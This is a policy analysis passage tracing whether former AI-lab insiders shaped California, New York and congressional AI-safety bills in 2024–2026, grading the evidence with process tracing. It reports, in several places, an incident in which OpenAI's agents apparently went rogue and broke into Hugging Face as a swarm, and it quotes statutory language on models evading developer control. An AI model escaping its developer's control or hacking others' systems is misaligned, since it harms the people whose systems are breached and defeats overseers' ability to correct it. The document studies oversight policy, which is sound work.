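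The veterans' bills also came up in a state with no veterans' lobby, whereas a senator in 2026 hears about AI from companies, campaigners, voters, newspapers and the president. Camp and colleagues mention the piranha problem, a statistical argument that many influences on the same decision cannot all have large, consistent and independent effects. One more briefing on whether to slow AI down should therefore change fewer minds than a briefing on tax relief for disabled veterans.

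This applies to some AI bills more than others. Most members have probably never thought about whether an employment contract should be able to waive a whistleblower's rights, and a former insider may be the only expert who calls about such a narrow point. On a bill like that, the 5 points from the veterans' bills are a reasonable first guess, though an optimistic one if companies are lobbying against it.

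### No trial of former insiders

No published experiment appears to have tested AI experts or former lab staff as messengers to legislators. Recent trials involving both AI and policymakers are about AI as a research tool. In *Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis*, registered for 2025, Italian policymakers choose among summaries of evidence by experts, by AI, and by AI under expert supervision. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* is a trial of an AI system for economic policymakers in Sri Lanka, dated July 2026 to January 2028.

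Congress has too few members for a proper test of briefings. Suppose 10% of members would cosponsor an AI bill anyway, and a briefing raises that to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 680 legislators in each group, but Congress has only 535 voting members. If they briefed a random half of Congress on one bill, the smallest effect they could reliably detect would be about 8 percentage points, which is more than the caucus staffer achieved under easier conditions.

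Researchers could get more data by briefing each member on several AI bills from a longer list, as Zelizer did with veterans' bills, or by working in state legislatures, which together have more than 7,000 members. They could then compare a caucus staffer, a professor and a former insider as messengers, and test whether a warning is more persuasive when the messenger gave up a lot to resign.

Campaigners might not agree to such an experiment, because they would have to leave some legislators unbriefed at random, including ones whose votes they want. The college lobbyist insisted on contacting a handful of party leaders regardless of the random assignment, so the researchers left them out of the experiment. An AI group would probably insist on contacting committee chairs, who decide which bills get a hearing. Researchers would then have to study the histories of particular bills to learn whether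 former insiders influence the chairs.

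## State and city bills that former insiders backed

*Process tracing* tests whether one event caused another in a single case by checking the steps that should connect them. It works well for bills because legislatures keep dated drafts. If a former insider changed a bill, they must have made their request before the change, the new text should resemble what they asked for, and the sponsor may have credited them. Evidence against their influence would include an earlier draft that already had the provision, a closer match with someone else's proposal, or a sponsor who was already committed to the change.

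Some of these clues are much stronger than others. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera called a test that a true explanation has to pass a *hoop test*, and one that a false explanation would hardly ever pass a *smoking-gun test*. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a witness shaped a clause. Timing is a hoop test, because the witness must have spoken before the clause appeared. If half of all witnesses who had no influence would also pass, then passing raises the chance only to 33%, while failing lowers it to zero. Copied wording is a smoking-gun test. If it turns up in 30% of cases where the witness shaped the clause and in 2% of the others, finding it raises the chance to 79%, while not finding it lowers the chance only to 15%.

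A former insider might win attention for an issue, prompt a legislator to introduce a bill, change the bill's content, or help get it passed. These outcomes are worth judging separately because someone can easily succeed at one and fail at the next.

### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its final version applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and keep the ability to shut a model down. According to the veto message from the Office of the Governor of California (2024), the bill would also have put duties on companies that supply computing power and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

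Former insiders mostly asked the state to pass the bill, not to change it. On 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. Two weeks later, OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it opposed the bill and supported federal regulation. Saunders and Kokotajlo replied the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024). They were "disappointed but not surprised" by their former employer's position, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024). Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed the bill on 9 September.

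These letters came too late to have had much influence on the bill's text. On 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), who still objected to the bill, noted that the Assembly had already amended it substantially. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote their letter three days later. Both chambers had passed the bill before the 120 employees published their statement. The whistleblower section, which was closest to Kokotajlo's own experience, had been in Wiener's first draft in February, before Kokotajlo left OpenAI.

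Anthropic, by contrast, got the text changed. It sent Wiener a list of amendments in July, and in August he said he had accepted several. One change stopped the state from seeking penalties before any harm had occurred or become imminent. Anthropic then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested. Anthropic's influence is easy to trace because it made a specific request, the sponsor acknowledged it, and the text changed to match. Anthropic also had much more bargaining power than former insiders who would back the bill in any form, because its support was in doubt.

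Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that its threshold, based on a model's size and cost, would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous and so give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Most opponents had made different arguments. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) warned of "untenable liability risks", the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said the bill would duplicate federal work, and the venture capital association NVCA (2024) said it would harm innovation. Newsom also noted in his veto message that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Economic worries may therefore have influenced him more than his stated reasons suggest, but the message isn't enough to establish that.

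Former lab staff were on both sides of the bill. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, and Fei-Fei Li, a former chief scientist at Google Cloud, publicly opposed it. When Newsom vetoed it, he announced that Li would help advise the state on what to do instead.

### California's SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began in February 2025 with two of the less disputed parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster. In June, an expert group that Li co-led published advice to the state favouring transparency and incident reporting, and Wiener added such requirements in July. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

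SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. They must also summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. This second requirement relates directly to Kokotajlo's worry about labs automating their own research, but he wants outside access, which goes much further than a summary written by the lab. The law doesn't include a shutdown rule like the one in SB 1047. An early version required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement shortly before the final vote. Toner and Saunders had both favoured outside audits in principle.

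SB 53's whistleblower section comes closest to what former insiders requested in the "Right to Warn" letter. Large developers must give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and regularly brief directors on the reports. Frontier developers may not use contracts to stop covered staff from reporting a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general or federal authorities. SB 53 does not provide the independent body or the protection for going public that the signatories also wanted.

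The section also covers fewer people than SB 1047 would have, because its special protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Coxon worked on pretraining, so he would probably not have qualified. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 might have, but the law protects reports to public authorities and to responsible people inside the company, not to outside organizations such as METR. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report illegal conduct, but it helps less when the danger involves nothing illegal.

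Trade groups opposed SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements instead, and Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before he signed it. In its findings at the start of the law, the legislature credits the expert group, which is nearly conclusive evidence of the group's influence. If Li counts as a former insider, she is the former lab employee with the best-documented influence on SB 53, though she had opposed SB 1047.

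There is less evidence that the OpenAI whistleblowers shaped SB 53. The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements gave Wiener a vivid reason to keep the whistleblower section, but he had written its first version before the dispute became public. A former technology worker's influence is clearer in the case of California's Silenced No More Act, which lets workers talk about discrimination and harassment even if they have signed a nondisclosure agreement. Ifeoma Ozoma, who had worked in the industry, cosponsored the act, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). Her role is on the record because California allows an outside person or group to be a bill's official sponsor. The outside sponsors of SB 1047 and SB 53 were advocacy groups such as Encode, not organisations of former lab staff.

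### New York's RAISE Act

New York Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating substantial changes. The legislature's version, which technology trade groups had lobbied against, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law drops the ban on release, and its maximum fines are a tenth as large.

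| | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
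| Special whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Staff who assess or manage critical risks | None |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Status, December 2026 | Vetoed | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

RAISE now defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words as SB 53. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The causes it lists include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", a phrase also found in SB 53. Two legislatures are unlikely to have chosen the same thresholds and wording by accident, so the match is very strong evidence that California influenced New York. It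 also leaves little in the final law that any former insider could have written.

Hinton publicly supported RAISE, but there is no sign that former insiders proposed particular clauses. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) reports that Bores has a master's degree in computer science and that the attorney general's office helped draft the bill, so the expertise could have come from them. The first draft, from March 2025, had a section protecting employees, a provision many former insiders care about, but the sponsors removed it before the legislature voted. Its removal mattered less than it would have in most states, because New York's general labour law already protects current and former employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

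Legislators may also learn less from RAISE's incident reports than former insiders would like. Bot Mutiny points out that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI would therefore not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in as a loss of control, although another part of the definition might have covered it.

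The state has set up more enforcement than the law's modest fines might suggest. A new office, DIGIT, will collect the reports, publish annual reviews of model safety and recommend changes to the law (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Large developers must also register with the office and file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk. In November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate enforcement unit (*New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats*, 2026). James can sue over false statements about catastrophic risk as well as missing reports (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). But a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, so bad publicity may deter the labs more than the fines would. Federal attempts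 to override state AI laws could also leave the new office with little to enforce.

### The New York City package

Speaker Menin unveiled ten AI bills on 25 September 2026. The main one, Intro 2602, would ban anyone from selling or deploying an AI model in the city unless an outside validator had checked it and it had a kill switch. The fine would be $25,000 per instance, according to AlleyWatch's *Should AI Be Regulated City by City?* (2026), an opinion piece that criticises the plan. Other bills would:

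- let people sue an AI company if a third party harms them by exploiting its weak safeguards
- ban false or misleading claims about safety
- make city contractors report AI safety incidents within 24 hours
- make city agencies report how AI affects their workforce
- pay whistleblowers a share of the fines the city recovers

Testimony given on 5 October cannot have caused the council to introduce the bills, because Menin had unveiled them ten days earlier. Coxon's resignation on 8 September could have prompted the eight new bills, but they would have had to be drafted quickly, since Menin unveiled the package 17 days later. The other two bills are older. The US Chamber of Commerce's testimony, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026), lists the package as Intros 2599 to 2606, 161 and 504. The council numbers bills in order and held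 a hearing on Intro 891 in June, so Intros 161 and 504 must have existed before both the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation.

Menin was interested in AI well before either event. In October 2024 she presented a bill on city agencies' use of AI (citymeetings.nyc, 2024, *Council Member Julie Menin discusses AI governance and introduces Intro 926*). A year later, in a New York City Council statement (2025), she was still promoting it as a source of "clear, responsible standards". In *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026), she gave the lack of federal regulation as the main reason for the new package, and compared the package to "When Cities Take the Lead", a course she had taught at Columbia University. She had also run the city's consumer protection department, so she was used to thinking of AI as one more product to regulate.

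Pressure for AI regulation also came from other sources that month. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), published on 15 September, called for AI guardrails, and two days later James urged AI workers to use her office's confidential whistleblower portal. The New York City Council's headline announcing that the companies would testify mentioned "recent incident reports" but not resignations. Menin's kill switch also had precedents in SB 1047 and in a July proposal by two members of Congress.

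The whistleblower reward is the measure most plausibly traced to former insiders. Menin, a sponsor of the bill, told Chen that whistleblowers were "why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI" and deserved to be "protected, rewarded and heard". Her words suggest that their example helped inspire the bill, but the "Right to Warn" signatories had asked for protection from retaliation, not for money. Paying informants is also a much older idea. The US Securities and Exchange Commission does it for financial fraud, and New York City has for years paid residents a share of the fine when they report an idling truck.

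WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI* calls the reward scheme a pilot and the first of its kind in the country. If the scheme paid 10% to 30% of each fine, as the commission does, a whistleblower would earn $2,500 to $7,500 from a $25,000 fine. Few lab employees would risk their careers for that. But Menin has said the fine would apply to each agent if a swarm of agents broke the rules. For a swarm of a thousand, like the one that attacked Hugging Face, the fines would total $25 million and the reward would be $2.5 million to $7.5 million. By Spence's reasoning, a reward that large would make a warning less convincing as a costly signal. But the city would pay only after recovering a fine, so people with unfounded complaints would earn nothing.

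The Chamber opposes the reward because it could encourage speculative lawsuits, but supports protecting employees who report genuine dangers in good faith. It also wants the council to limit Intro 2602 to high-risk uses and require documentation instead of approval. Its complaint that the bill is too broad is partly justified, because even a small firm that uses an AI assistant might count as deploying one. Intro 2602 would do little about Kokotajlo's main worry, automated research inside the labs, because it would regulate only models that companies sell or deploy in New York.

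None of the ten bills appears to have passed by early December 2026. On 12 November the council voted 44 to 5 to ban *surveillance pricing*, the use of personal data to charge customers different prices for the same thing, according to Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*. Menin sponsored that bill too, but it was not part of the September package. EPIC's *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing* identifies it as Intro 891, which had its hearing in June. State legislators had passed a similar bill that month, according to Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*. Consumer and privacy groups had campaigned for the city's ban, which deals with the cost of living, a subject far removed from the former insiders' main one.

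Intro 891 took about five months to go from hearing to vote. At that pace, the council would vote on the September package in about March 2027, so the lack of a vote by December is weak evidence of whether the former insiders persuaded anyone. The amended texts will be better evidence. If the council narrows Intro 2602 to high-risk uses, the Chamber can credibly claim to have changed it. Any added rules for models that labs use only internally most likely came from the former insiders' testimony.

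### Grading the evidence

In the table, "strong" means that dated documents or a sponsor's own words connect former insiders to the outcome, and no other explanation is equally good. "Moderate" means that the timing and substance are consistent with former insiders' influence, but also with another explanation. "Weak" means that former insiders backed the measure but little else connects them to the result. The grades don't count Li's role, which would raise the grade for SB 53's content to strong.

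| Measure | Attention | Introduction | Content | Enactment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Moderate: their letters made national news, but so did the companies' opposition | None: Wiener had published an outline in September 2023, before the OpenAI whistleblowers left | Weak: the whistleblower section came first, and Anthropic won the August changes | None: Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 53 | Weak: Wiener already wanted a second attempt | Weak to moderate: it began with whistleblower protection, months after the OpenAI dispute | Moderate: the anonymous channel matches one of their requests | Weak: the expert group and Anthropic's support explain it better |
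| RAISE Act | Weak: Hinton's endorsement gave it some publicity | Weak: the sponsors had expertise of their own | Weak: the final text largely follows California's | Weak: Hochul signed only after rewriting it |
| New York City package | Strong: the council subpoenaed two of them and heard all three first | Moderate for the reward bill, weak for the rest | Weak: its main bill does not address internal use of AI | None so far |

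New York City's grades fall from left to right, as former insiders got a great deal of attention there but no law yet. This fits the prediction that briefings change what legislators work on more than what they pass. SB 53 is an exception, because former insiders seem to have influenced its content more than the attention it received.

The state bills also support the prediction that a warning becomes law where a proposal is ready and fewer people can block it. California enacted whistleblower protection for AI workers seven months after Wiener announced it in SB 53, using text he had mostly drafted the year before. Grassley's federal bill on the same subject has been pending since May 2025. But a single opponent can still stop a state bill, as the governor did when he vetoed SB 1047.

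Some of these grades could be too low, because private conversations leave no trace in a bill's drafts. For example, Kokotajlo or Coxon may have spoken to Menin's staff in early September. New York's freedom of information law applies to the city council, so a researcher could ask for its correspondence with them. BetaNYC has also published 45 council documents from the October hearing, including the briefing paper that staff wrote three days beforehand. A researcher could check which of the paper's arguments cite former insiders and which cite the companies' own incident reports.

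## Congress after the September 2026 resignation

Coxon's resignation is a better test of a former insider's influence than any of the state bills, because a reporter had described the mood in Congress just beforehand. Coxon posted his warning on the evening of 8 September 2026. Four days earlier, in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, Irwin (2026) had asked people on Capitol Hill whether members would do anything about that summer's AI incidents, and the answer was usually a polite no.

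A later event may have happened only because of the resignation, happened sooner because of it, or simply coincided with it. Coxon cannot be credited with anything announced before 8 September. If a lawmaker cites him or his colleagues, that is evidence that he had influence, but most of what followed has two other strong explanations: AI systems had been breaking into other people's computers, and the AI companies' own chief executives were asking for regulation.

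### What Congress was already doing

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the sponsors cited the break-in. According to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them or shut them down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do it.

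Obernolte introduced a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, on the same day. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements as independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary from the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic cosponsor (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, 2026).

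Most of the FRONTIER Act cannot have been a response to the break-in. Mollenkamp reports that Obernolte and Trahan had already published a 269-page earlier draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the month before. But the break-in gave the bill's supporters a good argument. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican who had helped release that draft, said in a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

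Lab staff, most of them still employed, had also influenced a federal bill before Coxon resigned. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. Congressman Whitesides's office describes his Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to that statement. The bill would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, track how well AI systems can develop their successors. The office's account is nearly conclusive evidence that the statement influenced the bill, and no evidence connects a former insider to a federal bill as clearly.

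Other members wanted hearings or a stronger bill. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, pushed for a September markup of the FRONTIER Act and new language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Sanders, Casar and Trahan had each called for hearings on the break-in, and 20 representatives had signed a letter asking House Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule them. Irwin found no committee moving to hold one.

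Sanders and Casar had also announced a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Irwin had listed it in her newsletter on 4 September, before Coxon resigned. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) could give the impression that Coxon inspired the bill, because it reported two days after the resignation that Sanders agreed with Coxon and "would soon introduce" such legislation. Irwin also reported that posts by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and by Cotra about the break-in, which Cotra had investigated from outside OpenAI, had caught Sanders's attention. Evidently, a good account of an incident by an outsider can have some of the same effect on legislators as a resignation.

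### The warning and how far it spread

Coxon wrote in a seven-post thread that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources. He denied that the warning was a marketing stunt, which sceptics often suspect when people from AI companies talk about extinction. The posts the press quoted contain no proposal for a law, so nobody can trace his influence by looking for his wording in a bill.

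He also gave up his Anthropic equity, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). None of it had vested after four months, but it could still have been worth a great deal. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Without knowing the size of his grant, a legislator can't tell how much he gave up. None of the members Solender quotes mentioned the equity. Sanders instead stressed that the warning came from the people building the technology.

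The Associated Press reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post, gives 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI. That implies about 6 million views for Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment team and was far better known in the field. X counts views, not people, so both figures overstate the audience, but their ratio is probably a fair guide to how the two audiences compare.

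Coxon's colleagues made his warning harder to dismiss. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He also wrote that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that extinction could come in the next few years. Within days, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, but also set out how Anthropic would continue building, according to paddo.

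These replies make it harder to judge the influence of former insiders from this case, because Congress heard from one person who had left Anthropic, several who still worked there, and then the chief executive. If Anthropic had flatly contradicted Coxon, his resignation might have had much less effect. His contribution to any later event can't be separated from his colleagues'.

### What followed, and why

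| Date in 2026 | Event | Effect of the resignation |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Members introduce the Kill Switch and FRONTIER bills | None, because they came first |
| By 4 September | Sanders and Casar announce a superintelligence ban | None, because it came first |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns | – |
| 9 to 11 September | Dozens of members call for action | Caused much of it |
| Same week | Hawley opens an investigation of OpenAI | Added an argument and may have sped it up |
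| By 11 September | Senator Ruben Gallego proposes a select committee | Probably prompted the proposal |
| 14 September | Trump calls the danger from AI a "hoax" | Indirect at most |
| 15 September | Hawley and Blumenthal press for a vote on their AI bill | Probably sped it up |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Indirect at most |
| 30 September | Hawley's subcommittee holds a hearing | May have sped it up |
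| 4 October | Trump announces an AI task force | Indirect at most |
| 19 November | Three House members outline the SAFE AI Act | One influence among several |
| By 4 December | Senator Adam Schiff introduces the MONITOR Act | Probably sped it up |
| By 4 December | Trahan revises the FRONTIER Act | No clear connection |

The burst of statements is the easiest effect to establish. Solender writes that Coxon "kicked off the frenzy" and that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, then called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI the day after Coxon resigned. Twenty members had signed the letter about hearings before he spoke, so the number of worried members may have grown less than "frenzy" suggests. But they certainly became more vocal, and the break-in doesn't explain why they all spoke in the same three days,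 because it had happened seven weeks earlier.

Hawley's letter to Altman is the best evidence that the warnings reached a particular senator. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* quotes him as writing that three Anthropic researchers had said that week that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within the next decade. He did not name them in that sentence. Hubinger had given a figure of over 10%, so Hawley was probably relying at least partly on someone who still worked at Anthropic. Hawley may also have given a longer timeframe than Hubinger did, since the blog post gives Hubinger's estimate as covering "this decade", which ends in about four years, while Hawley's wording allows ten.

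Hawley cited the researchers, but he would probably have written much the same letter if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic, perhaps a little later and with one argument fewer. He wrote that he was opening the investigation in response to OpenAI's own report on the break-in, which he criticised for redacting important details. He called the company's handling of the test "reckless" because staff had not taken more drastic action once they knew their agents had gone rogue. His questions and document requests were about that incident and OpenAI's procedures.

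The hearing followed from the investigation and was about rogue agents. Kokotajlo testified but Coxon did not, although Coxon was willing to speak and did so in New York the following week. The incident therefore explains the hearing better than the resignation does. Only 26 days before the hearing, Irwin had found no committee planning one. That is a fast change, but the Senate was then in recess until 14 September, so some of the apparent acceleration may only reflect senators returning to work.

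Other people did use the resignation as an argument. On 16 September, the day of Sanders's private briefing, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), cited both the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts". The coalition presented the two together, as most members of Congress did, because each makes the other more persuasive. Legislators could otherwise dismiss an escaped agent as a software fault or a warning as speculation.

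### The White House

On Monday 14 September, President Trump posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX", according to Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026). He blamed a "SICK conspiracy" for efforts to limit the technology. Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ blasts data center opposition* (2026) reports that he was pushing back against Amodei, Altman and Musk, although the timing suggests an answer to Coxon. Trump also said that he was a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

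Fifteen days later, Trump had OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a safety agreement he called "morally binding". The companies promised four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by their boards. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start".

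Coxon could have influenced the accord through the chief executives. His resignation led Amodei to say publicly that he mostly agreed. That weekend the heads of several AI companies suddenly seemed to agree on the need for regulation, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). Trump attacked the idea on Monday but settled for self-regulation two weeks later. Of the three links in this chain, only the first has direct evidence, in Amodei's own words. If each link had a 70% chance of being real, the whole chain would have a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34).

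The other explanations are simpler. Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to a series of AI safety failures, and does not mention Coxon. Chief executives had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, so their worry about automated research was not new. The accord may have served the companies as well as the president, because voluntary promises can weaken the case for a statute.

The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that the task force has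 since set deadlines under the accord. Six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Toner and Saunders had asked the Senate for independent audits in 2024. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline will not have broken the law, and companies that meet it will have hired their auditors before the standards are published.

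### Who resisted

Republicans controlled both chambers in September, and their leaders scheduled no vote on AI safety. Speaker Johnson told CNN that he preferred a "partnership" with AI companies. The following week he took up a bill about data centres, whose electricity use voters were already complaining about. Moran, who had cosponsored the Kill Switch bill, responded to the alarm by writing that "we need AI to flourish" and asking for prudent policymaking.

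Congress also had very little time to act. When Solender wrote on 11 September, the House was due to sit for four more days before the November election and then leave for six weeks. Irwin had counted about eight working weeks left for the Senate in 2026, three of them before the election, and expected the rest to go mostly to the annual defence bill. A member fully convinced by Coxon could have written a letter or announced a bill in that time, but could not have got a complicated bill through both chambers. A former insider who wants a vote would do better to resign in January of an odd-numbered year, when a new Congress has two years ahead of it.

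*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed the leaders anyway to hold a vote on their AI bill. Meanwhile, senators on the Commerce Committee were negotiating their own bipartisan bill. OpenAI was the most supportive of those talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that the bill would let the industry regulate itself.

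Some Democrats were unconvinced too. A ranking member, the most senior member of the minority party on a committee, told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who came with "extreme predictions like that" usually damaged their own credibility. This is one lawmaker's view, but Democrats won both chambers in November, and a ranking member normally becomes the chair when the majority changes. The lawmaker may therefore soon decide which AI bills one committee considers.

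Nobody has tested whether milder claims would have worked better on that lawmaker. If Coxon believed what he wrote, he could hardly have made them honestly. But he could have led with what he had seen himself, such as staff who no longer checked AI-written code carefully. A sceptic can accept that evidence and act on it without sharing his view of extinction.

Companies that call for regulation can also resist particular rules. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. The article is an opinion piece by a journalist who favours strong rules, but it is still a good reason to compare what an executive says about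 a resignation with the text the company sends to Congress.

### A committee for AI

Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, a panel that a chamber sets up to deal with one subject, within three days of the resignation. Lieu had also pitched the idea privately to House Democratic leaders. Some members disliked the idea because the panel might take work from existing committees, but Solender's sources thought it had a decent chance.

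Select committees vary widely in power. The House Select Committee on the Climate Crisis, which sat from 2019 to 2022, could hold hearings and recommend laws but could not send a bill to the floor. An AI committee with the same powers would give former lab staff a regular place to testify, but its chair could not advance legislation.

Some supporters of the plan believed Coxon, but the sceptical ranking member supported it for a practical reason. The lawmaker said it would be "a waste" for committee staff to spend their time learning about AI when a select committee could do the work. Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying, which treats staff time as the scarce resource, would predict something similar.

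Senator Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, called on 29 September for a Senate version, a bipartisan select committee on AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). After the election, the idea became part of the contest to lead the Senate Democrats. John Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, that the Senate was "acting too slowly" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). In the letter, he suggested a select committee with real power and resources, and said senators should consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people in control. Van Hollen replied four days later with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*).

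Hickenlooper cited warnings from AI experts in general, along with energy bills, water use and young people's job prospects. By then Coxon's message had become part of a much larger set of complaints. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports that Democrats were still debating how to act in the next Congress. None of these committees existed by early December.

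### Three bills at the end of the year

By early December Congress had three serious frontier AI bills, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None appears to have come out of the Senate Commerce talks. All three would set up a new regulator in the Department of Commerce, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

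| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
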